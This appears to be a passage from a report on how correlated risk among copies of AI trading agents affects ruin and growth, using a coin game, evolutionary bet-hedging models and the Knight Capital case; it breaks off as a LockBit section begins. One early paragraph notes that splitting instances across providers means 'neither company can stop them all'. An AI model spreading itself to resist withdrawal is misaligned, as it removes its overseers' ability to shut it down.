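Choosing models from different families may reduce joint failures only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average ρ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' error rates varied far more from pair to pair, so replacing a model with a less reliable one from another family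 could easily make joint failures more common.

It may be better to choose models by how differently they produce their answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) selected groups of five models this way, and the groups' majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than those of equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested agents that use tools.

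Mixing models helps most when a single model is withdrawn. If half the instances run on one company's model and half on another's, neither company can stop them all. But the instances are then no longer strictly copies of one another, and they may not all follow the same strategy equally well.

Mixing strategies has a more serious limit. Suppose ten copies bet on the same toss, with five staking everything and five staking the Kelly fraction. After the first loss, the five aggressive copies have nothing and the five moderate ones have 80% of their money. The lineage survives, but the aggressive strategy ends unless the moderate copies fund it again. Competition has still favoured the moderate strategy, but within one lineage rather than between rivals.

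Having some copies bet on tails would also lower ρ, but tails comes up only 40% of the time, so those copies would lose money on average. An owner who wants to lower ρ and keep an aggressive strategy needs separate coins, meaning favourable bets with unrelated outcomes. Using a different model for each copy does not change a toss that they all share.

### The range that the evidence supports

| Situation | ρ between two copies or models | Basis |
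|---|---|---|
| Same model, same task | About 0.3 to 0.9 | Repeated runs in Mustahsan and colleagues and *cua-speedrun* |
| Different models, same question | About 0.25 to 0.5 | Tests by Gorbett and colleagues, Chen and Kohli |
| Same model, unrelated tasks | Near 0 in ordinary conditions | Probability theory; not measured in commercial use |
| Same bet on the same event | 1 | Follows from the bet |
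| Withdrawal of a shared model | 1 for the copies it covers | Follows from the decision; frequency unknown |
| One attack that reaches every copy | Unknown | No direct measurement |
| Habits spread through shared records | Unknown, but the influence can be strong | Experiments by Vaid |

All the measured values come from tests in which failure meant a wrong answer or an unfinished task. None of the tests measured how often copies lose their capital together, which matters most for ruin. An agent can complete its task perfectly and still lose its stake, as when a copy calculates the Kelly fraction correctly but the coin comes up tails.

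Estimates of ρ for a group of betting copies should therefore start with what they bet on. If they all hold the same position, ρ is close to 1 even if their models differ. It may be close to 0 for identical copies with unrelated positions, until an attack, a crash or a withdrawal affects them all. Companies that run agents for many customers could measure ρ from their own records by comparing how often two copies suffer large losses on the same day with how often they would if their losses were unrelated. They would need several years of records to capture enough of the rare events that matter most.

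## How copies change the amount of risk that competition rewards

In the coin game, competition rewards a lone agent for staking 20% of its money and penalises larger stakes. A lineage that divides its money among several copies can profit from much larger stakes, provided the copies win and lose at different times. Biologists and economists have studied the same question in animals, where many individuals inherit the same taste for risk and may or may not share the same luck.

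### Independent and shared risk

Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, describe a population in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring and then dies. Suppose the number is one or three with equal probability. If the population is large and each individual's number is independent of the others', about half leave one and half leave three. The population then doubles every generation, a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69. If all individuals in a generation leave the same number, the population triples in half of the generations and stays the same size in the rest. Its growth rate is then (ln 3 + ln 1)/2, or 0.55, which corresponds to growth of 73% a generation instead of 100%.

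In general, if x is the number of offspring, the growth rates are

ln E[x] under independent risk and E[ln x] under shared risk.

Under independent risk, a strategy's long-run growth rate is the log of its mean growth factor. Under shared risk, it is the mean of the log, which is lower unless the factor never varies. Two strategies with the same mean therefore grow equally fast under independent risk, however much their results vary, and selection favors neither. Under shared risk, the strategy with more variable results usually grows more slowly.

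Kelly's growth rate is also a mean of the log. Lewontin and Cohen's *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (1969) is an early treatment of the idea in biology, and *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that what biologists call geometric-mean fitness appears in finance as the Kelly criterion. A lone gambler is like a population that shares every risk, because all her money depends on the same toss.

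Robson (1996) showed in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* that in a random environment, selection produces individuals who are less averse to independent risk than to risk that affects everyone at once. Hanson (1997) summed up the result in *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing list message. He expected "very little risk-aversion in a large genetic population regarding idiosyncratic risk", but strong aversion to risks correlated across the population. He suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents than about wars or plagues.

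*The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) derives the same contrast mathematically for individuals who choose between two actions. They evolve to be risk-averse if reproductive risk is shared and indifferent to risk if it is independent. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* explains that members of a large population can all behave identically without endangering it when their risks are independent, because they are very unlikely to all have bad luck, but when risks are shared, some members need to behave differently so that a few survive.

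Most real risks fall between these extremes. *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (Frank, 2011) shows that when many individuals follow a strategy and their outcomes have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average outcome is about ρσ², the same as for 1/ρ independent individuals. Frank applies this to investors as well as genes, so a strategy usually does worse in the long run the more closely its followers' returns move together.

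### Pooled copies in the coin game

*An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) works out what happens when a group pools its resources and divides them equally after every round. Its model uses continuous random growth, but the idea works the same way for the coin.

Suppose a lineage has two copies, each with half the money, and each copy stakes half of what it has on its own toss. With probability 0.36 both win, and the lineage's wealth rises by 50%. With probability 0.16 both lose, and it falls by 50%. Otherwise one copy's gain cancels the other's loss. The growth rate is

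0.36 ln 1.5 + 0.16 ln 0.5 = 0.035,

whereas a lone agent with the same stake shrinks at 0.034 a round. With very many copies, almost exactly 60% win each round, so the lineage's wealth grows steadily by 10% a round, a growth rate of ln 1.1, or 0.095.

| Copies that pool their money | Growth rate at a 20% stake | Growth rate at a 50% stake | Value of ρ above which 20% grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
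| 1 | 0.020 | −0.034 | 20% always grows faster |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.085 | 0.47 |
| Very many | 0.039 | 0.095 | 0.51 |

In the middle columns, every copy has its own toss. The last column covers shared risk, where all the copies bet on the same toss in a fraction ρ of rounds and on separate tosses in the rest. The correlation between two copies' results is then ρ. The lineage grows like a lone agent in the shared rounds, so its overall growth rate is ρ times the rate for one copy plus (1 − ρ) times the rate for several.

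With two copies, caution becomes better again once a small fraction of the rounds have shared tosses. The 50% stake does slightly better than the cautious one when the tosses are separate (0.035 against 0.030) but much worse when they are shared (−0.034 against 0.020). With very many copies, the advantage and disadvantage are about the same size, so the 50% stake remains better until roughly half of the rounds are shared. The correlations measured for copies attempting the same task fall on both sides of that limit, though they do not concern financial losses.

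### How far the Kelly fraction rises

Neither 20% nor 50% is the best stake for most lineages. To estimate the best one, let m be the average return per dollar staked and s² its variance. For the coin, m is 0.2 and s² is 0.96. When stakes are small, an agent that stakes a share f of its wealth grows at about

g ≈ mf − s²f²/2.

This is highest when f = m/s², or 21% for the coin, close to the exact Kelly fraction of 20%.

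Pooling leaves the average return unchanged but reduces the variance. The variance of an average of N results with correlation ρ is s² multiplied by

[N + N(N − 1)ρ]/N² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

The best stake is therefore m/s² divided by the same expression. In other words, N copies multiply the Kelly fraction by about

1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Two independent copies double the amount of risk that competition rewards, and ten copies with a correlation ρ of 0.5 multiply it by 1.8. The multiplier never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies the lineage has. Its formula is the same as the one for the effective number of independent models, which Kohli calculated for groups of AI judges.

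| Copies | ρ | Best stake by the approximation | Exact best stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 38% |
| 3 | 0 | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 36% | 34% |
| Very many | 0.5 | 40% | 36% |
| Very many | 0.1 | Over 100% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.01 | Over 100% | 96% |
| 10 | 0 | Over 100% | 99.9% |

The approximation works well for moderate stakes. It fails for large ones because it accounts for how much results vary but gives too little weight to the rare rounds in which everybody loses.

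A lone agent's money stops growing at a stake of almost exactly 38%, but that stake is the Kelly fraction for a pair of pooled copies with separate tosses. It gives the pair a growth rate of 0.039, twice that of a lone agent staking 20%. After 100 rounds the typical pair has about 52 times its starting money, compared with 7.5 times for the typical lone agent. About half of the improvement in growth rate comes from pooling, and the rest comes from the larger stakes that pooling makes worthwhile. In a market where only some agents can run independent copies, competition will therefore favour lineages whose members take risks that look too large for a single agent.

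### Staking everything

If a lineage has a fixed number of copies that pool their money and stake all of it every round, they will eventually all lose in the same round and have no money left to divide. Ten independent copies have a 0.4¹⁰ chance of all losing in a given round, so they last about 9,500 rounds on average, compared with 2.5 for a single agent.

A little shared risk shortens this greatly. If 1% of the rounds are shared, the chance of losing everything in a given round is

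0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ = 0.0041,

and the lineage lasts only about 240 rounds on average. Extra copies can hardly help, because the copies lose a shared toss once every 250 rounds on average. A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to detect in an owner's records, yet here it shortens the life of the lineage by a factor of about 40.

Keeping a tiny reserve lets the copies recover after they all lose. Ten independent copies that stake 99.9% of their money lose almost everything in such a round, but they otherwise grow so fast that they typically recover in about 50 rounds. This assumes that money is infinitely divisible. If the lineage starts with $25 and loses 99.9% of it early on, it has two and a half cents left, too little for all ten copies to place a one-cent bet. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* makes the general point that the strategy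 with the highest long-run growth rate need not be the one most likely to survive.

There is one way to stake everything forever and possibly survive, which is for a copy to use its winnings each time it doubles its money to start another copy that bets on its own toss. The number of copies then follows the branching process described earlier, so a lineage that starts with ten copies has less than a 2% chance of dying out. But the lineage needs an ever-growing supply of separate, favourable bets, and it is certain to die out if the copies share even a few rounds.

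### What fails without pooling

Having many copies helps much less if each keeps its own winnings. If a copy stakes half its money each round, its money still shrinks at a rate of 0.034 a round in the long run. If ten copies each stake everything on their own toss, all of them run out of money within about six rounds on average, because the winners don't fund the losers.

The lineage's total wealth may grow for a while because a few copies are exceptionally lucky. After several rounds, most of the expected total belongs to copies that have won about 82% of their tosses. The share of such copies falls by about 10% each round, so the lineage soon has none. Ten separate copies that each stake half their wealth should keep up with the average growth of 10% a round for only about 20 rounds, and a million copies for about 125. After that, growth slows, and eventually the total shrinks at the same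 rate as a single copy's wealth.

Animals do not have to pool their resources to avoid this, because each of a lucky parent's offspring faces its own risk. But a lucky agent's fortune depends on a single bet unless the agent shares it or pays for more copies that bet separately. Copying the program therefore gives the advantage of a large population only if the money is also spread across separate bets.

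Pooling can be worth doing even with a less successful partner. Peters and Adamou work out when a fast-growing member of a group gains by sharing with a slow one. In the coin game, suppose one copy stakes half its money on the 60% coin, another stakes half on a fair coin, and the two pool their money. The second copy has no edge, but the pair shrinks at only 0.017 a round, half as fast as the first copy would alone.

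Peters and Adamou also point out a weakness in the arrangement. The copy that has just won could raise its expected wealth by leaving with its winnings, even though its wealth would grow more slowly in the long run. Whether it would leave depends on how much it values the other copies' money, and Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that training can influence this.

Their model also leaves out the cost of pooling. For two copies that each stake 20%, pooling raises the growth rate by just under 0.01, so a transfer fee of 1% of their wealth per round would cancel the benefit. At a stake of 50%, pooling raises the growth rate by 0.069, and the same fee would cancel only about a seventh of the benefit. Copies that pool their money in one account also share the risk of losing that account.

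The supply of good bets also limits how much copying can reduce a lineage's risk. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) finds that as more members join a group that pools its resources, the group's growth rate approaches that of the average outcome, but notes that such models fit poorly where resources or space limit growth. If a market offers only three unrelated favourable bets, a fourth copy has to take the same bet as one of the others and does little to reduce the lineage's risk.

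### Shared risk in growth rates

*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) seems to contradict the claim that shared risk lowers long-run growth. In its model, the population grows continuously, and changes in birth and death rates that affect everyone at once leave long-run growth the same as if each rate had stayed at its average.

Robson and Samuelson explain that the two results are consistent and differ only in what they compare the risk with. Suppose that all copies of an agent multiply at a rate of either 0 or 0.2 a month, with equal probability. After one month at each rate, there are e^0.2, or 1.221, times as many copies. Two months at the average rate of 0.1 would give the same result, so the risk does not appear to slow growth. However, the monthly growth factors are 1 and 1.221, which average 1.111, and two months of growth by that average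 factor would give 1.234 times as many copies. Compared with this steadier alternative, the risk does slow growth.

A bet's terms are in money, so it is natural for a betting agent to compare outcomes by growth factors. A 50% stake on the coin adds 10% to the agent's money on average, and the agent would gain a great deal if it could have that 10% for certain. In logarithmic growth rates, a win is 0.405 and a loss is −0.693, with an average of −0.034, so the lineage shrinks. The risk is neutral in these terms, but the rates already include the growth lost to it.

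Robatto and Szentes also treat sudden losses separately. Robatto told the Wisconsin School of Business that whether a risk is shared or independent matters for natural disasters, which do a lot of damage in a short time, but not for gradual changes such as variations in the food supply. A month of expensive computing power that slows the copying of every agent resembles a poor harvest. A lost stake or a deleted account is closer to a natural disaster, so the penalty on shared risk applies.

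Robson and Samuelson show that if individuals cannot reproduce until they reach a certain age, shared variation in their birth rate after that age leads to slower growth than a constant rate with the same average. A lineage whose new copies need several weeks of set-up before they can pay for others has a similar delay. In Robson and Samuelson's model, however, rare shared changes in death rates lead to faster growth than a constant death rate with the same average.

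### When copies inherit a good or bad outcome

In the models above, a new individual's luck does not depend on its parent's. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, study what happens when offspring inherit the outcome of a parent's gamble, as when a child copies its parent's way of finding food. They find that the population then grows faster than it would under either independent or shared risk, so selection can favour gambling.

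In Heller and Robson's example, each individual has a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and a 90% chance of a birth rate of zero, and nobody dies. If the rate is not inherited, the population grows by the expected birth rate, 0.5% a year. If offspring inherit their parent's rate and each individual draws a new one every 100 years on average, the population grows by 4.1% a year, according to their formula. Families with the high rate multiply while the others don't grow, so about 82% of the population eventually has the high rate, even though each draw has only a 10% chance of producing it.

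How long a good outcome lasts matters more than how likely it was. The population's growth rate is at least the highest possible individual rate minus the rate at which individuals draw again, however small the chance of drawing the highest rate. If individuals drew again every two years on average, the population in the example would grow by only 0.55% a year. Heller and Robson conclude that selection can produce a taste for long shots even in creatures that avoid most other risks. *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking* also suggests that inheritance beyond the genes is important, because in its model the cautious type has the advantage as long as parents pass on only their genes.

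Competition could reward risk more among AI agents than among animals, because a copy can inherit everything in its parent's notes. If one agent in ten discovers a profitable way of trading, its owner can start a hundred copies that already know the method, and loses little money on the nine that failed. Copying would then favor agents that try things that usually fail. The argument does not apply to the coin tosses. An agent that has won five tosses can give its copies the money, but their chance of winning the next toss is still 60%.

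Copies that inherit a successful method also share risk again, because they all depend on that method. Heller and Robson studied this problem by simulating 3,000 individuals in 300 families. Each family had a birth rate of either 0% or 2% a year, and everyone had a 1.4% chance of dying each year. Occasionally a whole family drew a new birth rate, and individuals sometimes moved to another family and took on its rate. They ran the simulation 15 times for each of ten ratios of moving to redrawing, keeping the total rate of change at 2% a year.

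When individuals moved rarely, the population grew at first, but a couple of successful families came to make up most of it. When those families drew the low rate, the population shrank, and in the example runs it died out. When moving was as common as redrawing, the largest family never held more than about 2% of the population in the example run, and the population grew at about 0.01% a year, as the theory for an infinite population predicts. This suggests that the owner of a lineage of agents should copy successful methods but keep some copies on different ones, even if those currently earn less.

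### Simulations of competing strategies

Biologists have also simulated competition between cautious and risky strategies. In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) had 5,000 simulated individuals choose between a safe option that always yielded 1.8 and a risky one that yielded 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability, for an average of 2. Each individual inherited a tendency to choose one or the other, with occasional mutations, and left offspring in proportion to its total payoff. The researchers ran each combination of settings 100 times, with each run lasting 2,000 seasons.

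They varied how closely each individual's luck followed conditions shared by the whole population, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation ρ between two individuals is the square of this number. They also varied how many choices an individual made before reproducing. At settings of 0 and 0.25, where ρ is at most 0.06, nearly every individual ended up choosing the risky option. At higher settings, populations whose members chose only once or twice before reproducing evolved to play safe.

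We can check this against the mean of the log. For individuals that choose only once, the risky option yields an average of 2 + 1.8c across the population in a good season and 2 − 1.8c in a bad one, where c is the setting. The growth rate is half the logarithm of their product, or ½ log(4 − 3.24c²). This falls below the safe option's growth rate when c² exceeds about 0.23, so the safe option should win once ρ passes 0.23. The simulated results fit this prediction.

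When individuals made ten choices before reproducing, they nearly always evolved to take the risk, even if all of them had the same luck. Payoffs within a lifetime added up instead of multiplying, so good and bad results largely cancelled out. An agent gets a similar benefit if it makes many small bets of a fixed size and only afterwards decides how much to reinvest, but not if it stakes a share of its whole wealth on every bet, because then its results multiply.

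In a further simulation, Haaland and colleagues gave individuals different energy reserves. Caution then won only when individuals made very few choices and both their reserves and their luck were highly correlated. Copies with different amounts of money or different clients might likewise be less exposed to a shared shock than their identical bets suggest, though Haaland and colleagues did not model anything like a copy that can go broke.

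Selection can also penalize independent risk when few individuals compete. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, evolved digital agents that gambled once in their lives. Each agent inherited a number χ between 0 and 1 and received a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was 1 for every χ. Agents left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and 1% of the offspring mutated. If selection had favored neither high nor low risk, the average χ would have stayed at 0.5.

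In simulations by Hintze and colleagues, safer strategies spread in populations of 100. The agents' average chance of a payoff rose to 0.69 over 950 generations, averaged over 1,000 runs. Populations of 5,000 or more evolved little or no preference between safe and risky strategies. The difference agrees with a formula by the geneticist John Gillespie, in which independent risk reduces a strategy's fitness by its variance divided by the size of the population. A strategy with a one in ten chance of a payoff of 10 has a variance of 9, so it loses 9% of its fitness in a population of 100 but less than 0.2% in a population of 5,000. Safer strategies also lost their advantage when agents could repeat the gamble many times or had a large guaranteed income.

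The size of the local group mattered more than the size of the whole population. Hintze and colleagues divided 16,384 agents into 128 groups of 128, and risk aversion evolved even when half of the agents changed groups every generation. Overton and Sharkey (2021) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, for networks in which only the neighbours of an individual that dies compete to fill its place. When each individual has few neighbours, selection can favour a strategy with less variable results, however large the network is.

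A very large payoff is partly wasted in a small group. Suppose five agents divide a market in proportion to their payoffs. Four of them always get 1, and the fifth has a one in ten chance of getting 10 and otherwise gets nothing. When it wins, it gets 10/14, or 71%, of the market, so its expected share is only 7%, compared with 20% if it had also played safe. Against 999 cautious rivals, the same gamble reduces its expected share by less than 1% of what it would get by playing safe. An aggressive strategy could therefore have thousands of independent copies and still be at a disadvantage if each copy competes with only a few rivals.

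Stronger competition may have the opposite effect. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulations with more competing types in a finite population produced a preference for risk, possibly because an average result is no better than a bad one when many rivals compete for few places. Kolodny and Stern (2017) also simulated agents in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* and found that population size, how agents reproduce and how many decisions they make in a lifetime can all affect which strategy wins, sometimes in unexpected ways.

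The penalty on shared risk also depends on how common a strategy already is. In Frank's model, where two strategies with independent luck compete for a limited total, shared risk reduces a strategy's expected success by ρσ² times its share of the population. While a strategy is rare, its gains in a good year come mostly from its rivals. Once it is common, its members mainly compete with one another, so each gains little from a good year they all share. The penalty would be almost zero for an aggressive lineage with 1% of a market, and fifty times larger for one with half the market. Early success is therefore weak evidence that an aggressive strategy can hold a large share of the market.

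## Restarting after ruin: staying in existence without regaining market share

A lineage can lose all its money at once no matter how many copies it runs, for example if every copy stakes everything on the same coin toss. It can bet again if an owner, an investor or a government gives it new seed capital. But new capital doesn't change the strategy that lost the money, and the lineage's rivals have kept theirs in the meantime.

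### Wealth moves to the faster grower

In economics, the market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets eliminate bad investors. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes it as the claim that the investors who survive are those with the most accurate beliefs, or equivalently those who grow their wealth fastest, as Kelly's gambler does.

In the coin game, an agent that stakes 20% grows at 0.020 a round and one that stakes 50% shrinks at 0.034, a gap of 0.054. If each starts with half of the market, the agent that stakes 50% is never ruined in the narrow sense, but its share typically falls to about 0.4% after 100 rounds and 0.002% after 200.

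A very small disadvantage can have the same effect if it lasts. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies investors who learn as they go, and finds that an investor's regret (how far it falls short of the best strategy in hindsight) can shrink towards zero while its market share also goes to zero. Suppose an agent's growth rate is 1/t lower than its rival's in round t. The average shortfall goes to zero, but the total grows like the logarithm of t, so the agent's wealth relative to its rival's falls roughly as 1/t. Retraining a failed agent until it is almost as good as its rivals may therefore not restore its market share.

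The hypothesis fails in incomplete markets, where people's taste for risk can affect who survives. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in complete markets, where people can trade against every possible outcome, survival depends only on beliefs and patience, not on taste for risk, if the market distributes goods efficiently. In a later paper, they add that the survival conditions in their 1992 and 2006 results are necessary but not sufficient.

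The result for complete markets concerns people who plan their spending and trading over time, so it does not cover an agent that stakes half its money every round whatever happens. The gap of 0.054 still puts that agent at a disadvantage.

### Restarts put a floor under the loser

Suppose an agent stakes everything on every toss, and a funder gives it another $25 whenever it loses. After any given round it has $25 with probability 0.4, because it has just lost, $50 with probability 0.24, and so on. Its median wealth stays at $50 however long the game lasts. Over 300 rounds, the funder pays for about 120 restarts, or $3,000. A Kelly bettor who starts with $25 typically has about $10,500 after the same number of rounds.

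Restarts have turned a final state into a floor, but a floor doesn't make the agent grow.

A funder who pays in proportion to the size of the market can do better. Let x be the aggressive agents' share of the market, d the gap between the two growth rates, and c the money that restarts add each round, as a share of all the wealth in the market. If both groups grow steadily, x changes each round by about

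c(1 − x) − dx(1 − x).

The first term is what the new money adds, and the second is what the aggressive agents lose to their faster-growing rivals. The two balance when

x = c/d.

If restarts inject 0.1% of total market wealth each round (c = 0.001) and d = 0.054, the half-stakers settle at c/d, or about 1.8% of the market. If c is larger than d, no balance exists and the aggressive agents eventually own almost everything, but only because the funder keeps giving them money.

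| Share staked | Gap behind the Kelly bettor | Market share if restarts add 0.1% a round | Injection needed each round to hold 10% of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.005 | 19% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 0.023 | 4.4% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 0.054 | 1.8% | 0.54% |
| 75% | 0.239 | 0.4% | 2.4% |

New money helps slightly aggressive strategies far more than very aggressive ones, which need it most. Keeping the half-stakers at 10% of the market costs 0.54% of the market's total wealth every round, or 5.4% of the half-stakers' own wealth.

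These shares assume steady growth, which makes them too low when everybody bets on the same toss. A run of heads then lifts the half-stakers' share well above 1.8%, and the injections keep it from falling far during a run of tails. Their median share is just under 3%, but their average is roughly 7% because they occasionally hold a large part of the market for a while. If the funder instead spreads the money over many pooled copies with separate tosses, the gap can disappear, as it did for pairs of copies that each staked half.

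The half-stakers' share also depends on the seed capital growing as fast as the market. Suppose the funder adds a fixed $25 each round, which is 0.1% of the market's initial $25,000. The half-stakers' total wealth levels off at about $740, because at that point the 3.4% they lose each round equals the $25 added. The Kelly bettors' wealth keeps growing, so the half-stakers have about 0.4% of the market after 100 rounds and 0.05% after 200, and their share tends to zero.

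### Random growth with resets

The same pattern appears in a more general model. *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting* (Stojkoski, Sandev and colleagues, 2021) studies a fortune that grows by random percentages in continuous time, with average growth μ and variance σ². An outside event returns the fortune to its starting value at random moments, at a rate r. Without these resets, its long-run growth rate would be μ − σ²/2.

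With resets, the long-run growth rate is zero. The fortune at any moment depends only on what has happened since the last reset, which on average was 1/r ago. Its logarithm therefore stays in the same range however long the process runs, so dividing it by the elapsed time gives a rate that approaches zero. Stojkoski and colleagues prove that this also holds for the average wealth of any fixed number of such agents.

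A growth rate of zero is better than the half-staker's −0.034 but still worse than the Kelly bettor's 0.020.

If the reset rate r is larger than μ, expected wealth settles at r/(r − μ) times its starting value, which is double when μ is 2% and r is 4%. If r is smaller than μ, expected wealth grows without limit although the long-run growth rate is still zero, because a few agents that have gone a very long time without a reset own most of the total.

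The all-in bettor with a funder is an example of this second case. Each toss multiplies its expected wealth by 1.2 and adds $10, since there is a 40% chance that it receives a new $25. A funder who looks at expected values sees growth of more than 20% a round, while the agent's median wealth stays at $50.

The model resets agents regardless of wealth, whereas a funder restarts only agents that have lost. This difference doesn't affect the all-in bettor, which has a 40% chance of being wiped out on each toss no matter how much it has won. A half-staker that gets new money only when it falls below a minimum keeps its winnings for longer, but its fortune always drifts back down to the minimum, so its long-run growth rate is also zero.

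### Wealth, running copies and adoption

An aggressive strategy can do badly by wealth but well by another measure, such as the number of agents running it. Suppose one owner runs 1,000 all-in bettors and restarts each as soon as it loses, while another runs 1,000 Kelly bettors. The all-in bettors always make up half of the running agents, even as their share of the wealth falls towards zero. Restarting them costs the first owner about 400 new seeds, or $10,000, every round, so the number of copies depends on the owner's budget as much as on the strategy's merits.

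Users and developers also exert selection when they choose which agents to run, recommend or imitate. If they choose by recent results, they may favour the strategy that market selection works against. Suppose all 2,000 agents start with $25 and bet on separate tosses. After 50 rounds, about six of the all-in bettors will have won at least their last ten tosses, so each will have at least $25,600. The luckiest of the Kelly bettors will probably have less than $10,000, and a typical one will have about $70. A ranking by current wealth would put all-in bettors at the top, and anyone who copied them would adopt a strategy that on average loses everything within three rounds.

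An aggressive strategy can spread through adoption for as long as new users keep bringing money and don't see its failures. A ranking that counted every seed an agent had received would make those failures harder to overlook.

### Whoever pays for a restart also selects

A funder may stop paying for restarts. If there is a 90% chance after each failure that somebody pays for another start, the agent has ten lives on average. An all-in bettor that lasts two and a half rounds per life would play about 25 rounds in total. Ruin is then final, even though the backup is intact, because nobody wants to use it.

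The funder can also change the agent. If the owner of a half-staker restarts it with an instruction to stake 20%, the lineage grows as fast as its rivals from then on. The agent keeps its weights, its accounts and perhaps its customers, but loses its aggressive strategy. Competition has eliminated that strategy through the owner's decision, faster than a slow loss of market share would have.

An owner who restores the agent unchanged gets the strategy that failed, without any memory of the failure. An all-in bettor's checkpoint from before its first loss contains only wins, so if the agent estimates its odds from its own notes, it will conclude that it always wins. The Kelly fraction for a bet that always wins is 100%, so the agent's records would support the all-in betting that ruined it.

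The obvious remedy is to record the loss in the agent's notes before restarting it. The owner should be selective about what to record, since notes can also pass on bad habits.

An owner can't easily tell from a single loss whether a strategy is bad. Even the Kelly bettor loses 40% of its tosses, so an owner who abandoned every strategy after one loss would abandon the best one too. The owner also needs to know how much the agent staked.

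### When repeated attempts pay

A funder may still have good reason to restart an aggressive agent. If seeds are cheap and one success makes up for many failures, the agent does not need to win most of the time. The case for restarting is strongest if the winner can stop betting and keep its winnings, for example because it has gained a market position that later rivals can't contest.

In the coin game, suppose a market position goes to the first agent that turns $25 into $25,600. An agent that bets everything each round needs ten wins in a row, which has a probability of 0.6%. If its funder restarts it with $25 after every loss, it needs about 165 attempts on average, which take about 410 rounds and cost about $4,100 in total. A Kelly bettor typically reaches the target in about 350 rounds with a single $25 stake. If there is no deadline, the cautious Kelly strategy is therefore the better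 choice.

A deadline reverses the result. If the position goes to whoever reaches the target within 50 rounds, the restarted all-in bettor has about a 10% chance of winning it, using about 20 seeds, or $500. A Kelly bettor given the whole $500 at the start has only about a 2.2% chance, because its money grows too steadily to increase fifty-fold in time. A funder who values the position at much more than $5,000 should pay for the restarts.

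The main question is whether the prize lasts. If the winner has to keep betting to hold its position, it will lose that position within a few rounds. A rival can also imitate the funder as easily as it can imitate the agent. If ten funders each spend $500 on the same race, at most one gets the position.

Restarting can also be worthwhile when conditions change. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality*, the arrival of new investors makes the market selection hypothesis fail. People who grew rich by being right in the past set the market price, and people whose beliefs fit the present become rich only later.

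Something similar would happen in the coin game if the chance of heads rose from 60% to 75%. The Kelly fraction would be 0.75 − 0.25, or 50%, so the half-stakers would have the best strategy. They would grow at 0.131 a round, compared with 0.081 for agents that still staked 20%. Starting from the 1.8% of the market that restarts had preserved, they would reach half of it in about 80 rounds. A funder who keeps a losing strategy going is in effect buying insurance against a change in the odds, but storing the strategy as a backup and starting it when the odds change would be cheaper.

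### Knight Capital: intact software and lost capital

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost a large amount of money in less than an hour in August 2012, although its programs remained on its servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting meant to activate the new code activated the old function instead. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of this function that counted the shares already traded, and had not tested the function again. When the market opened on 1 August, the server therefore kept sending orders to the exchanges even after the customers' orders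 had been filled.

In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. The account where these positions built up had a $2 million limit, but trading did not stop automatically when the account passed it. Knight lost more than $460 million. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

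Rolling back to an earlier version made matters worse. While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still held the old function, so they began to make the same mistake as the eighth.

Restoring a backup could not have reversed the trades, because they had been made with other firms. Knight needed capital to continue, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings. The trading business survived as a subsidiary of the new company.

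The case also shows how a restorer can fix too little. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that the firm never considered whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. After the second loss, the SEC required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its software and risk controls.

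Knight's losses confirm that capital can be lost for good even when every file is intact, and that the people who provide or permit a new start can set conditions. They are not evidence about how aggressive strategies fare in competition, because Knight had not chosen one.

### LockBit: restored servers and missing partners

LockBit is a criminal group that supplies ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Partners called affiliates carry out most of the attacks and keep most of the ransom. According to Cisco Talos, LockBit accounted for more than 25% of the victims that ransomware groups listed on their public "leak sites" in the two years before February 2024.

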